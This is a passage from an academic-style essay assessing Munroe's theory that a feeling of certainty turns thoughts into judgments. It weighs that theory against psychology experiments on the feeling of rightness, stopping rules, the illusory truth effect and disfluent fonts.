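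Greely (2023) argues in *Nonconceptual Metacognition* that any creature able to perceive and also to remember or imagine must be able to tell these states apart to survive for long. He thinks experiments on rats and mice show that they can, although they have no concept of a mental state. If he is right, this kind of monitoring evolved early, and Geach's remark may describe few of the thoughts that animals actually have.

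Some psychologists and philosophers make the stronger claim that people accept an idea in the course of understanding it, and can reject it only afterwards. Spinoza held this view, whereas Descartes made assent a separate act. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert tested Spinoza's view with Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone in 1990. Participants read statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words, such as "a monishna is a star", and then learned whether each one was true or false. On some trials, a tone interrupted them as they took this in, and they had to press a button. They later tended to remember interrupted false statements as true, but interruption did not make them remember true statements as false. Gilbert concluded that they had accepted each statement at first, and that the interruption had prevented them from rejecting the false ones.

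In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov suggested that Gilbert's participants had little to store when a statement was false, because learning that a monishna is not a star tells a reader almost nothing. When they used statements that were informative even if false, interruption no longer led people to remember the false ones as true. Tobias Richter and his colleagues found in 2009 that people who already knew enough about a subject could reject statements about it quickly, even when distracted. Gilbert's participants also may never have believed the false statements as they read them. Some might have forgotten the label and guessed "true" when a statement looked familiar. So the experiments support at most a limited default, in which distracted people with little else to go on tend to end up treating a statement as true.

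Munroe also has reason to reject the stronger claim, which Rivadulla-Duró quotes from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum, that people cannot even contemplate a proposition before believing it. If Mandelbaum is right, anyone can believe that she is ten feet tall, at least for an instant, just by thinking it. Munroe denies that anyone can, even for a moment. To keep both the default and that denial, he has to hold that monitoring restricts a thought before it begins to act as a belief.

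The default rule is also hard to combine with the threshold rule, which requires certainty. If thoughts function as judgments by default, they do not need to feel certain, and only uncertainty or an imaginary source changes how they function. A thought that monitoring has not yet assessed is already a judgment under the default rule but not under the threshold rule. Munroe describes what happens to thoughts that feel certain and to those that feel uncertain, but not to thoughts with neither feeling.

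He could say that the default applies only to minds without monitoring, and that in humans monitoring gives every thought some degree of certainty. That would remove the conflict, but the default would then explain nothing about ordinary human judgments. He could instead keep the default for people too, but then an unquestioned thought could be a judgment without any feeling of certainty, so certainty would not be what makes it a judgment.

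### Why nobody can believe at will

If someone offered you a million dollars to believe, even for a moment, that you are ten feet tall, you could easily imagine it, but Munroe observes that you could not believe it, even if you thought that you ought to. No reward could make you seem to remember a game of billiards with David Hume either, or make the words on this page seem really to wiggle. Philosophers often explain the first failure by saying that belief aims at the truth, but Munroe argues that all three probably have a common explanation, which a theory about belief alone would miss.

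Applied to thoughts in words, his argument runs as follows:

1. A sentence functions as a judgment only if the thinker is certain enough of it.
2. She can produce almost any sentence at will, but she cannot directly control how certain she feels about it.
3. Any sentence she adds in support, such as "I do believe this", needs enough certainty too.
4. So she cannot make a sentence function as a judgment just by deciding to.

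The third step starts a regress, but the regress ends once the person has a thought she is certain enough of. For example, someone rejects the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem because she is certain that it makes the total $1.20, although she did not choose to be certain of this.

The argument also works only if she cannot control the acceptance threshold. Motives can still shift it, and one as strong as a million dollars might lower it enough for her to accept something she already found fairly plausible. That would be wishful thinking, which is common, and she would not have decided to do it. But no reasonable shift would get her to believe that she is ten feet tall.

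Munroe again appeals to ease to explain why people cannot make themselves feel certain at will. To imagine that she is ten feet tall, a person must combine ideas that do not belong together and suppress what she knows about her height. This takes effort, which lowers her certainty, so she should feel less convinced the harder she tries.

This works less well for thoughts that are easy to produce. "The number of stars in the galaxy is even" is a simple sentence that conflicts with nothing most people believe, and it is as easy to think as "the number of stars in the galaxy is odd". Yet nobody could come to believe either one for a reward, because they have no reason to favour one over the other, and effort has little to do with that. Munroe treats ease as only one cue among several, so he can accept this, but the other cues then have to explain much more than he uses them to explain.

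The experiments with striped patterns also cast some doubt on the idea that trying to produce a mental state always makes it harder to produce. Participants imagined the pattern deliberately, and this made them more inclined to report seeing it. But they were not trying to convince themselves that it was there, and a faint display gave them something they could mistake for the pattern.

### The hard-won proof

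A proof can take a great deal of effort and still leave a person completely convinced. Suppose a student notices that 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16, and wonders whether adding consecutive odd numbers from 1 always gives a square. She spends an evening on algebra and gets nowhere. Then she draws a three-by-three square of dots and sees that an L-shaped border of seven more dots makes it four by four. Each new border needs two more dots than the last, so the sum is always a square. She is convinced despite the long evening, so effort does not simply lower certainty.

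Munroe's claim covers only effort spent on thoughts that a person neither already believes nor could reach by rules she accepts. The student's conclusion follows by such rules, so the claim does not apply to her. But the mind does not know in advance which conclusions follow, and ease is supposed to be one of the ways it finds out. The fact that her conclusion follows therefore cannot by itself explain why it feels certain.

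A better reply is that monitoring responds to how easily she can follow the final argument and is largely unaffected by how long she took to find it. Once she has drawn the dots, each step is easy. This explains both her conviction and why she might have felt unsure an hour earlier, when she was relying only on the first few sums.

Other proofs never become easy in this way. A mathematician may have to work through sixty separate cases, none of which makes the result obvious. Afterwards, she is convinced because she believes she has covered every case and checked each one carefully. Going through them all again makes her more certain. This is concept-based monitoring, in which she relies on what she knows about her own work, and her effort counts in favour of the conclusion.

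So effort can increase certainty when a person uses it to find or check reasons, but it usually achieves little when she uses it only to insist. This brings Munroe closer to the philosophers who say the will is limited because belief responds to evidence, though he still offers an account of how that happens in the mind. It also leaves people an indirect way to believe what they want. If the student had spent the evening just repeating her claim about odd numbers, she might have become more confident of it too, because people tend to find repeated statements more believable.

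## Does the feeling of rightness decide when people stop thinking?

Munroe's model predicts that people will stop looking for an answer once they feel certain enough of one, whether or not they are right. Psychologists have measured both the feeling and the stopping, and people usually stop when the feeling is strong. It is harder to tell whether the feeling makes them stop, and whether someone who stops has made a judgment.

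### A quick answer and a chance to rethink

In 2011, Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook published experiments in which people answered each problem twice. In this two-response procedure, a participant gives the first answer that comes to mind and rates how right it feels. She then reconsiders the problem for as long as she likes and gives a final answer. The researchers record how long she reconsiders and whether she changes her answer.

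Suppose a hall contains 95 librarians and 5 racing drivers, and a participant has to guess the job of someone picked at random who loves speed. "Racing driver" comes to mind first, although librarians outnumber drivers nineteen to one. If that answer feels right, she will probably glance at the problem again and keep it, but if it feels doubtful, she is more likely to go back to the numbers. According to *Meta-Reasoning*, people spend little time rethinking after a strong feeling of rightness and are unlikely to change their answers, whereas after a weak one they take longer and change more often. *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on the use of response times in psychology, describes the same link for stereotyped answers to problems like this one.

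The link also appeared when 104 people did a version of Wason's selection task. In the usual form of this puzzle, people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". Many choose the cards that the rule mentions, the A and the 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. In this experiment, people chose the cards named in the rule more quickly, felt surer of those choices, spent less time rethinking them and changed them less often.

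The procedure works only if the first answer people give is the first that came to mind. Researchers normally ask participants to confirm that it was, and often set a deadline or give them something else to keep in mind so that they have little chance to think. *Meta-Reasoning* also reports good evidence that giving a quick answer first does not alter the final one. But everyone in these experiments has to return to the problem, even if they consider it settled. The time they take shows how readily they reopen a question, and someone who spends four seconds confirming an answer may have had no doubts about it.

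Vega, Mata and colleagues (2021), in *Metacognition in moral decisions*, used the procedure in two studies of moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answer that people can check by calculation. The feeling of rightness again predicted how long participants spent rethinking and whether they changed their response. It did not depend consistently on whether they had followed a moral rule or favoured the best overall outcome. Extreme judgments of either kind came more quickly and felt more right than moderate ones. The pattern therefore extends to moral questions, but the feeling is harder to separate from the judgment there. A person who calls an act completely unacceptable may already be committed to that view, and may only be reporting her commitment when she rates how right it feels.

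### A standard that falls with time

The simplest threshold rule, which Nelson and Narens's framework follows, gives each person a fixed standard for a whole set of problems, and she stops thinking when she reaches it. On a hard problem, someone who could never reach her standard would have to think forever, but people actually give up or write down an answer they doubt. Under this rule, people should also be about equally confident in all their answers, but they are usually less confident in the ones that took them longer.

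Ackerman proposed an explanation in *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014). Her participants looked for a word that combines with each of three others, such as "chair" for "rocking", "wheel" and "high". Every 15 seconds, they rated their confidence in the answer they were considering. Their confidence tended to rise as they worked, but they still ended up less sure of the answers that took longest. According to the model, people require less confidence in an answer the longer they spend on a problem. They also have a time limit and stop when they reach it, however unsure they are.

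Suppose a woman's standard after *s* seconds is t(s) = 0.95 − s/150, and she will spend at most 90 seconds on any problem. She checks her progress at the times in the table. All the values are invented.

| Seconds | Her standard | Certainty, easy problem | Certainty, hard problem | Certainty, very hard problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.90: she accepts it | 0.40: she continues | 0.15: she continues |
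| 30 | 0.75 | | 0.50: she continues | 0.20: she continues |
| 45 | 0.65 | | 0.60: she continues | 0.20: she continues |
| 60 | 0.55 | | 0.62: she accepts it | 0.20: she continues |
| 90 | 0.35 | | | 0.20: she runs out of time |

She accepts an answer to the hard problem at 0.62, although 15 seconds in she would have rejected one at 0.80. She runs out of time on the very hard problem. If she has to write something, she writes an answer that never met her standard, and under Munroe's rule she has not judged it to be right.

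People could have low confidence in slow answers even if their standard stayed fixed. With a standard of 0.60, for example, confidence might jump to 0.95 on easy questions but rise slowly to 0.61 on hard ones. People might also feel unsure of a slow answer simply because it was slow. Ackerman (2026), in *It's Time to Opt Out*, replies to this second explanation that people who judged their chances only by their effort would show a very strong link between time and confidence. The actual correlations are moderate, such as −0.42 in a study by Koriat and colleagues. But people could still use slowness along with other cues, as Munroe supposes they do.

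Answers in which people have very little confidence are better evidence. According to *Meta-Reasoning*, final confidence can be as low as 20 per cent even when participants could have answered "I don't know". It is hard to see what fixed standard such answers would meet. In Ackerman's 2014 experiments, people who had that option used it for the problems that took them longest, as would be expected if they stopped at a time limit. Their confidence in the answers they gave still fell the longer they took.

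This gives Munroe's acceptance threshold some empirical content. The thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95 in the bat-and-ball example were invented, but a psychologist can estimate real ones from how confident people are when they settle on answers after different amounts of time. Using such an estimate to explain the same answers would be circular, so it must also predict something other than those answers. The model predicts a curved relation between confidence and time. *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*, by Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov, examines this relation in real web searches as well as in problem-solving.

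The threshold should also change with the stakes. In 1996, Koriat and Morris Goldsmith let people withhold answers they were unsure of. Under one scoring scheme, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost one point, so answering raised a person's expected score whenever her chance of being right, p, was above one half. Under another, a wrong answer lost ten points. The expected score from answering was then p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, which is positive only if p is above about 0.91. The harsher penalty raised the share of withheld answers from 39 to 45 per cent, and people withheld answers they were more confident in than any they had withheld before.

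This resembles the case of the student who checked "ten cents" in the exam but not at lunch. But Koriat and Goldsmith measured which questions people were willing to answer, and someone may privately judge that she is right without wanting to risk ten points on her answer.

Treating the standard for stopping as the threshold for judging raises a further difficulty. The woman in the table is hardly more certain after 60 seconds than after 45, yet on this view her thought becomes a judgment because her standard has fallen. Munroe could accept this, since he thinks limited time properly influences how much evidence people require. But the woman might have decided that the answer was good enough to write down without taking it to be true.

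### Changing how sure people feel

Outside the laboratory, too, people who feel sure look for less information. *Thinking without knowing*, a study of confidence about blackjack strategy, cites research in which consumers who thought they knew more were less likely to use an educational website about buying a home, and spent less time on it. Such findings would also be expected if the feeling merely accompanied judgment. Searching might also make people less sure. *Controllability boosts neural and cognitive signatures of changes-of-mind in uncertain environments* compared tasks in which people could and could not choose what information to sample, and found that active searching went with lower confidence.

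To separate these possibilities, researchers need to change how confident people are without changing how often they are right. Kobe Desender, Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung did this with a visual task in *Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* (2018). They made the evidence worse either by weakening it or by making it more varied. For example, if people have to say whether a set of patches is redder or bluer on average, the patches might all be faintly red (weak evidence) or be a mixture that is red on balance (varied evidence). Participants were less confident with varied evidence than with weak evidence, even when they were equally accurate with both.

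Twenty participants could then get more information before answering. They did so more often when they were less confident, although their accuracy was the same. Desender and his colleagues found the effect again in a preregistered repeat of the experiment with 50 people and more levels of difficulty. Rahnev writes in *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* that psychologists have developed many manipulations of this kind over the past fifteen years, so confidence need not follow accuracy.

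Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019), in *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, tested whether confidence helped explain when people asked to see a display again, beyond the difficulty of the display. Their statistical model already included the average colour, the variety of colours, accuracy and response times. Adding confidence improved the model, and people asked to look again more often in the conditions that made them less confident (p = 0.003). None of the other factors then had a statistically significant effect, although the variety of colours and response time came close. The confidence ratings came from separate trials in which people could not look again, so giving a rating cannot have prompted anyone to ask.

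This is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation, but the researchers changed confidence by changing the evidence people saw. The colours in a mixed display visibly point to different answers, and a person might see that as a good reason to look again regardless of how she feels.

Changing how familiar the wording is comes closer to changing the feeling alone. In one experiment with the two-response procedure, people read opinions condemning behaviour widely considered immoral, worded either as familiar proverbs or as ordinary sentences with a similar meaning. People agreed more strongly with the proverbs, felt more certain that their response was right and revised it less. However, a proverb may also carry the authority of tradition, which would give people a reason to agree as well as a feeling.

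A little knowledge may have a similar effect. In a diagnosis experiment in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people given a little knowledge asked for further information 15 percentage points less often than people given no knowledge and 22 points less often than people given more. Munroe would expect this if learning a little made people feel surer than they should. If people asked less often simply because they knew more, those who knew the most should have asked least often.

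Sometimes a change in the feeling makes no difference to what people do. *Wang and Thompson explore meta-cognitive judgments and models* summarises work in which Selina Wang and Valerie Thompson gave people logic problems whose premises allowed either one possible arrangement or several. People answered the problems with one arrangement more easily and gave higher ratings of rightness, but this did not affect whether they chose to answer again. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) varied how long it took people to enter an answer they had already thought of. This changed neither the feeling nor how much people reflected, so it could not show whether one influences the other.

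People also differ in how they respond to uncertainty. In *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty*, participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, rated their confidence, and could then give up points for a clearer view. More dogmatic participants searched less when they were uncertain. Munroe can say that they have lower thresholds. But another person might have the same threshold and care less about finding out, and she would then stop without having judged anything.

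Confidence probably affects whether people look for more information, at least in quick visual decisions. There is less evidence that it does so in verbal reasoning, the case that matters most for Munroe's argument, and Wang and Thompson's result suggests that the effect may be weak or depend on the task.

### Deciding before the evidence runs out

In most of these experiments, researchers can tell that someone has stopped thinking because she answers. Balsdon, Wyart and Mamassian (2020), in *Confidence controls perceptual evidence accumulation*, looked for the point at which people stop using the evidence, even if they have to wait before answering. They showed 20 people a series of striped patches, four a second, and asked which of two categories the patches came from. The categories overlapped, so no single patch was enough to identify the category with certainty.

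In the first session, participants had to answer when they thought they had reached a given chance of being right:

| Target | Patches seen before answering | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 per cent | 6.5 | 72 per cent |
| 85 per cent | 11.5 | 80 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 15.0 | 82 per cent |

People waited longer when the target was higher, as a threshold rule predicts, although they fell short of the two higher targets. But they had been instructed to use their sense of how likely they were to be right, so the result shows that they could stop on that basis, not that they normally do.

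In the second session, participants answered whenever they felt ready, after about 10.5 patches on average. The researchers then replayed the same series without letting them choose when to answer. Removing two patches from the shortest series each participant had chosen made participants less accurate. Adding four patches to the longest did not make them significantly more accurate, although the extra patches contained useful evidence. A statistical model fitted the answers better when it included the assumption that people stopped using new patches once they had enough.

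Pupil measurements supported this. When people could answer freely, their pupils widened around when they responded. In the extended series, their pupils were widest roughly two to four seconds before the response, which suggests that they had already decided. A later analysis, in *Separable neural signatures of confidence during perceptual decisions*, found that the last four patches in extended series did little to help predict what people chose.

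So people can silently settle a question and ignore further evidence, even when they have to sit through it. That is close to what Munroe means when he says that a judgment ends inquiry. It's also better evidence than the time someone takes to hand in an answer, because these participants could not finish sooner.

However, Balsdon and colleagues found no sign that people stopped using new patches to judge their confidence when their choice stopped changing. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, models fitted the responses of 13 out of 15 patients better if evidence continued to affect confidence after a choice. In the best-fitting models, confidence was determined an average of 0.3 seconds after the choice. Munroe's rule is about people's certainty when they decide, which may therefore differ from the confidence they report.

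Participants whose confidence ratings better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones were also better at adjusting their stopping point to the target. Balsdon and colleagues think this is because the system that produces confidence also sets the limit on how much evidence people use. They leave it to future research to test whether the link is causal.

### Giving up and guessing

People also stop when they feel that they are not making progress. Ackerman has added a third stopping rule to her model, under which people give up when their confidence falls below a lower limit. If she is right, people keep thinking while their confidence is in the middle range and stop when it is high or very low.

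Her first experiment used analogies such as "chick is to hen as calf is to ...", where the answer is "cow". Participants chose an answer from a list, rated their confidence, and then either submitted the answer or withdrew it. They gained two points for submitting a correct answer, lost two for submitting a wrong one, and kept the same score if they withdrew.

| Group | Answers withdrawn | Confidence when submitting | Confidence when withdrawing | Withdrawn answers that were correct |
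| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 42 students, "I don't know" | 13.3% | 73.1% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| 50 people online, "I don't know" | 12.8% | 81.2% | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| 50 people online, "Skip" | 14.8% | 80.4% | 36.5% | 36.6% |

Withdrawing was usually the right choice, since most of the withdrawn answers were wrong. For submitted answers, confidence again fell as people took longer, with average correlations between −0.29 and −0.40, but for withdrawn answers the averages were close to zero. Ackerman concludes that the standard for giving up, unlike the standard for answering, stays the same over time. This experiment gives only modest support for that conclusion, because the students withdrew an average of about 3.5 of their 26 answers, too few for a reliable correlation in any one person. She reports the same stability in two further experiments with other incentives and tasks.

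A participant who picks "cow" with 30 per cent confidence and then withdraws it has stopped thinking about the problem, but she has not judged that "cow" is correct. At most, she has judged that she doesn't know. If stopping were enough to identify a judgment, every withdrawn answer would count as one.

Counting only submitted answers would exclude those cases, but it would include some guesses. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected score from submitting it is 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, which is positive whenever p is above one half. A participant who is 55 per cent sure of "cow" should therefore submit it, even if she regards it as little better than a coin toss.

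Fatigue is harder to interpret because it could affect either of Ackerman's original stopping rules. A tired student might lower her standard, in which case Munroe would say that she now judges her answer to be right. Or she might reach her time limit sooner and write down whatever she has. She would hand in the same answer either way, perhaps with the same confidence. Offering her a free hint after she had rested would help distinguish the two cases. She would probably want the hint if she had guessed, but she would have little reason to take it if she had judged that the answer was "cow".

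## What produces the feeling, and how often does it mislead?

Some theories of memory imply that people feel certain because they directly detect what they have stored. On these theories, the stronger a woman's memory trace of a name, the surer she feels of it. Koriat sets out a rival view in a chapter of Keren and Wu's *The Wiley Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making* (2015). On this view, people infer how likely they are to be right from cues, such as how quickly an answer came to them, without inspecting the truth of the answer or even the memory behind it.

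Some evidence for the second view comes from asking people to name the Canadian author of a novel called *The Last Bucket*. Many say the name is on the tip of their tongue, but the question has no answer. They cannot be detecting a trace of the name, so something else must produce the feeling, perhaps the familiar sound of the question.

### Speed and ease

Nelson and Narens found that people are more confident in answers they retrieve quickly, whether or not the answers are correct. In 1993, Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay sped up retrieval by having people read a list of words before a general knowledge quiz. The list included correct answers to some of the questions and plausible wrong answers to others. People then gave those answers more often, more quickly and with more confidence. This happened even with the wrong answers, although seeing a word in a list is no reason to think that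 it answers a question. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* describes a similar pattern in reasoning, where the ease and speed of an intuitive answer influence how right it feels.

Ease can even outweigh the content of what comes to mind. When Koriat and his colleagues asked people to list reasons for an answer they had given, those who had to list four ended up less confident than those who had to list one, presumably because the fourth was hard to find. But other studies in Keren and Wu's handbook found that people became more confident with more information, sometimes even as their accuracy fell. More information can therefore raise certainty by adding support for an answer, or lower it by making the person work harder.

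How effort affects the feeling depends on how the person explains the effort. In an experiment by Koriat and Ravit Nussinson, people studied material while making a facial expression that creates a feeling of effort. They expected to remember less when the researchers led them to attribute the effort to the difficulty of the material, and more when they attributed it to their own decision to try hard. These were predictions about memory, but Koriat's problem-solving experiments show the same two patterns in confidence. People spent longer on problems that carried a bigger reward and were more confident in those solutions. Among problems with the same reward, they were less confident in the solutions that took longer.

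This may be why the effort of checking sixty separate cases makes the mathematician feel surer. She can attribute the effort to her thoroughness rather than to a weak argument.

People may have to learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, suggest that people do this because ease and truth often go together in the real world. If so, it should be possible to teach them the opposite, and in one experiment people who had learned to associate ease with falsehood did rate repeated statements as less true.

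### Fitting with what one already knows

Ease and truth go together partly because people find it easier to process a thought that fits with their other beliefs. Munroe points to the repeated finding that lying tends to take more mental work than telling the truth. A liar must construct something she does not believe while holding back what she does. Readers also follow a coherent argument more easily than a muddled one. In both cases, the ease reflects something relevant to whether the thought is true.

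A claim can also be easy to process because the reader has seen it before, or because it is printed in a readable colour. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* attributes the resulting mistakes to people being more sensitive to their feelings than to where those feelings came from. A reader who finds a sentence easy may not be able to tell whether she is responding to the argument or to the colour of the print.

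In the Moses illusion, an answer comes easily because most of the question fits a familiar story. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the ark, the great majority say "two", even though they know Noah built the ark. Munroe takes this as a case where people treat an answer as something they believe because it springs to mind. But they might read "Moses" as "Noah". In that case, they judge that two of each kind went aboard, which is what the story says, and their mistake is in reading the question.

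### Agreement among one's own thoughts

Another cue is how much the considerations that come to mind agree. According to Koriat's self-consistency model, a person choosing between two answers samples clues from what she knows and picks the answer that most of them favour. Her confidence depends on how strongly the sample favours it. In effect, she treats the consistency of her thoughts as a sign that they are correct.

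Take the question "Is the capital of Australia Sydney or Canberra?" Sydney is larger, appears more often in the news and has the famous opera house, so most of the clues that occur to people favour the wrong city. Suppose that each person samples five clues and that each clue independently has a 70 per cent chance of favouring Sydney. Suppose also that a person's certainty equals the share of her clues that favour her answer, and that her acceptance threshold is 0.70. The numbers are invented, and the threshold is Munroe's rather than Koriat's. Out of 1,000 people, the expected results are:

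| Clues for Sydney and Canberra | People | Answer | Certainty | Result under Munroe's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5–0 or 4–1 | 528 | Sydney | 1.00 or 0.80 | Judge that it is Sydney |
| 3–2 | 309 | Sydney | 0.60 | Lean towards Sydney |
| 2–3 | 132 | Canberra | 0.60 | Lean towards Canberra |
| 1–4 or 0–5 | 31 | Canberra | 0.80 or 1.00 | Judge that it is Canberra |

The 837 people who wrongly choose Sydney have an average certainty of about 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the 163 who correctly choose Canberra. Sydney gets about five times as many answers as Canberra but about seventeen times as many judgments, because few of the people who choose Canberra are certain enough to meet the threshold.

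Koriat found this pattern in experiments on general knowledge and perception, and William Brewer and Cristina Sampaio found it in experiments on memory. Participants were more confident when they gave the popular answer, whether it was right or wrong. They did not need to know what others had said, since people with similar experiences tend to sample similar clues. When a person answered the same question several times, she was also more confident in the answer she gave more often.

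The model also offers an explanation of overconfidence. On this model, a person's confidence depends on how well her thoughts agree with each other, but researchers compare it with how often she is right. Someone who answers "Sydney" all ten times she is asked for the capital of Australia is perfectly consistent and wrong every time. People's thoughts nearly always agree with each other better than they agree with the facts, so their confidence tends to exceed their accuracy.

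### When people hear a claim again

People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for an apparent shortage of small studies with weak results in the literature, they estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), which they describe as small. The effect varied a good deal between studies, depending partly on what participants did when they first read the statements. Hassan and Barber showed people statements up to 27 times and found that truth ratings kept rising with repetition.

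Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested whether people rely on familiarity even when they know better, not just when they have nothing better to go on. Participants first rated how interesting they found 88 statements, believing that their ratings would help the researchers choose material for later experiments. The researchers told them truthfully that some of the statements were false. Participants then rated 176 statements on a six-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true", again knowing that some were false and that they had already read some of them. Finally, they answered 176 multiple-choice questions testing their knowledge of the facts.

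One of the false statements was that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Participants who had already read it tended to rate it as truer, even if they could later pick out "kilt" as the right answer. Munroe argues that this happened because the sentence was easy to process the second time, and they took the ease as a sign that they were remembering a fact. A slower search of memory would have led them to the correct word.

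Some independent evidence supports the idea that people mistake ease for remembering. The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories* reports a study in which people who had seen a claim repeatedly also tended to think they had known it before the experiment. This resembles the source-monitoring errors people make about events, except that here they mistake a sentence they saw recently for old knowledge.

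Fazio and her colleagues also asked whether ease or knowledge comes first. They compared two models of how a person decides to call a statement true. Let K be the probability that she retrieves knowledge that settles the matter, F the probability that ease leads her to answer "true", and G the probability that she guesses "true" when she has neither to go on. If she consults her knowledge first, the probability that she calls a false statement true is:

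*P = (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]*

If ease comes first, and she searches her memory only when the statement does not feel easy, it is:

*P = F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G*

The two models give the same results for someone who knows nothing about the subject, but very different results for someone who knows about it. The table uses invented values, with G at 0.50 and repetition raising F from 0.10 to 0.20.

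| False statement | "True" answers when new | "True" answers when repeated | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No relevant knowledge (K = 0), either model | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| Good knowledge (K = 0.90), knowledge first | 5.5% | 6% | 0.5 points |
| Good knowledge (K = 0.90), ease first | 14.5% | 24% | 9.5 points |

The model in which ease comes first fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better. However, *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) found a technical fault in the version of the other model they had tested. That version also assumed that people can recall what contradicts a false statement as readily as what supports a true one. With both problems corrected, neither model fitted clearly better across seven earlier datasets.

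The same paper reports an experiment with 198 people that included obviously false statements, for which the two models' predictions should differ most. Repetition still made people call these statements true more often, but the effect was only 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.37 for truths. The model in which knowledge comes first fitted these results well, and the other fitted them badly.

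In a second experiment, 126 students saw a hint before each statement. For example, before judging whether a helicopter is an aircraft without an engine, some read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. Helpful hints made the students more accurate without measurably reducing the effect of repetition. The model in which knowledge comes first again fitted the data better than its rival, though this time neither fitted closely.

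So knowledge probably protects people to some extent, especially against plainly absurd claims. Munroe can accept this more easily than his use of the sari example suggests. If "it's a kilt" comes to mind, that thought has its own feeling of certainty and can stop the person from accepting the sentence about saris. His model also allows both ease and knowledge to contribute to a single degree of certainty.

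A bigger difficulty is that a truth rating is not yet a judgment in Munroe's sense. A participant who moves from "definitely false" to the next point on the scale has become less sure that the sentence is false, but she still doesn't take it to be true. Repetition changes what she judges only if it moves her certainty past the threshold. People who must answer "true" or "false" may be guessing. To find out whether repetition produces judgments, researchers would have to look at what people do next, such as whether they use the claim as a premise or turn down a chance to check it.

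### Borrowed insight

A sudden solution to a puzzle often brings an "aha" experience, in which the answer seems obviously right. Ruben Laukkonen and his colleagues tested whether this experience could also make a claim seem true when the solution gives no evidence for it. In an experiment published in 2020, 300 people read factual statements that each had one scrambled word, which they had to unscramble before rating whether the statement was true. Suppose the statement is "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". A reader who works out that the first word is "lithium" learns what the claim is, but not whether it is correct.

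People gave higher ratings to statements whose scrambled word they had solved, including false ones, and the difference was larger when they reported an "aha" experience. Statements being easier to accept once people could read all of them would not explain why the ratings depended on whether solving the word felt like an insight. Some of that difference could still arise because participants decided for themselves which solutions counted as insights, and because they may have had more insights with words that suited the sentence.

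In later experiments, Laukkonen's group used broad claims about the world, such as that people's core qualities are fixed, and found the effect only when the insight and the claim occurred at the same time. This suggests that people were misreading the source of a feeling they had at that moment, rather than becoming more inclined to agree in general. These experiments matter for Munroe because the feeling comes from one piece of thinking but attaches to another. His threshold rule does not require the certainty to come from thinking about the sentence itself.

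### The hard-to-read font

Munroe also cites an experiment on his main example, the bat-and-ball problem. He writes that printing the problem in a hard-to-read font tends to reduce errors, because readers have to work harder, so "ten cents" feels less certain and they keep thinking. If this were true, it would be excellent evidence for his model, since the font gives people no information about the price of the ball.

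In a 2007 paper, Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer, Nicholas Epley and Rebecca Eyre reported giving 40 people the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test in either a clear or a degraded font. Those with the degraded font did much better. In other experiments, hard-to-read lettering or furrowing their brows also seemed to make people rely less on their first impressions. The researchers concluded that difficulty prompts people to reason more carefully.

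*Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the data from that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of more than 7,000 people. Frederick had devised the test. *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (The Learning Scientists, 2016) reports that the average score was 1.43 out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one. Both averages were below half, so there was room for scores to improve.

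Meyer and colleagues also tested whether the hard font helped depending on people's cognitive ability, how researchers presented the test, or the setting in which people took it, and found no benefit. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020), in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, tested whether the original effect depended on skill with numbers and also found no benefit. The 2007 result came from a sample of 40 and was most likely a fluke, so Munroe should not rely on it.

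The threshold rule could still be true without this result. A hard font reduces errors only if it makes the answer feel less certain, the drop in certainty is large enough to keep people thinking, and the extra thinking leads them to the correct answer, five cents. Test scores do not show which step failed. Meyer and colleagues did find that people took slightly longer with the hard font, but they may have spent the extra time reading.

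The first step is the most doubtful. A font affects how easily someone can read the question, whereas Munroe's explanation depends on how easily "ten cents" comes to mind. A reader may struggle to make out the question and still think of the answer as soon as she has read it. *When Prediction Errors Become Beliefs* (Brouillet, 2026), a theoretical paper that has not been peer reviewed, notes that some effects of fluency on belief are less reliable when they depend on how easy something is to see than on how easy its meaning is to process.

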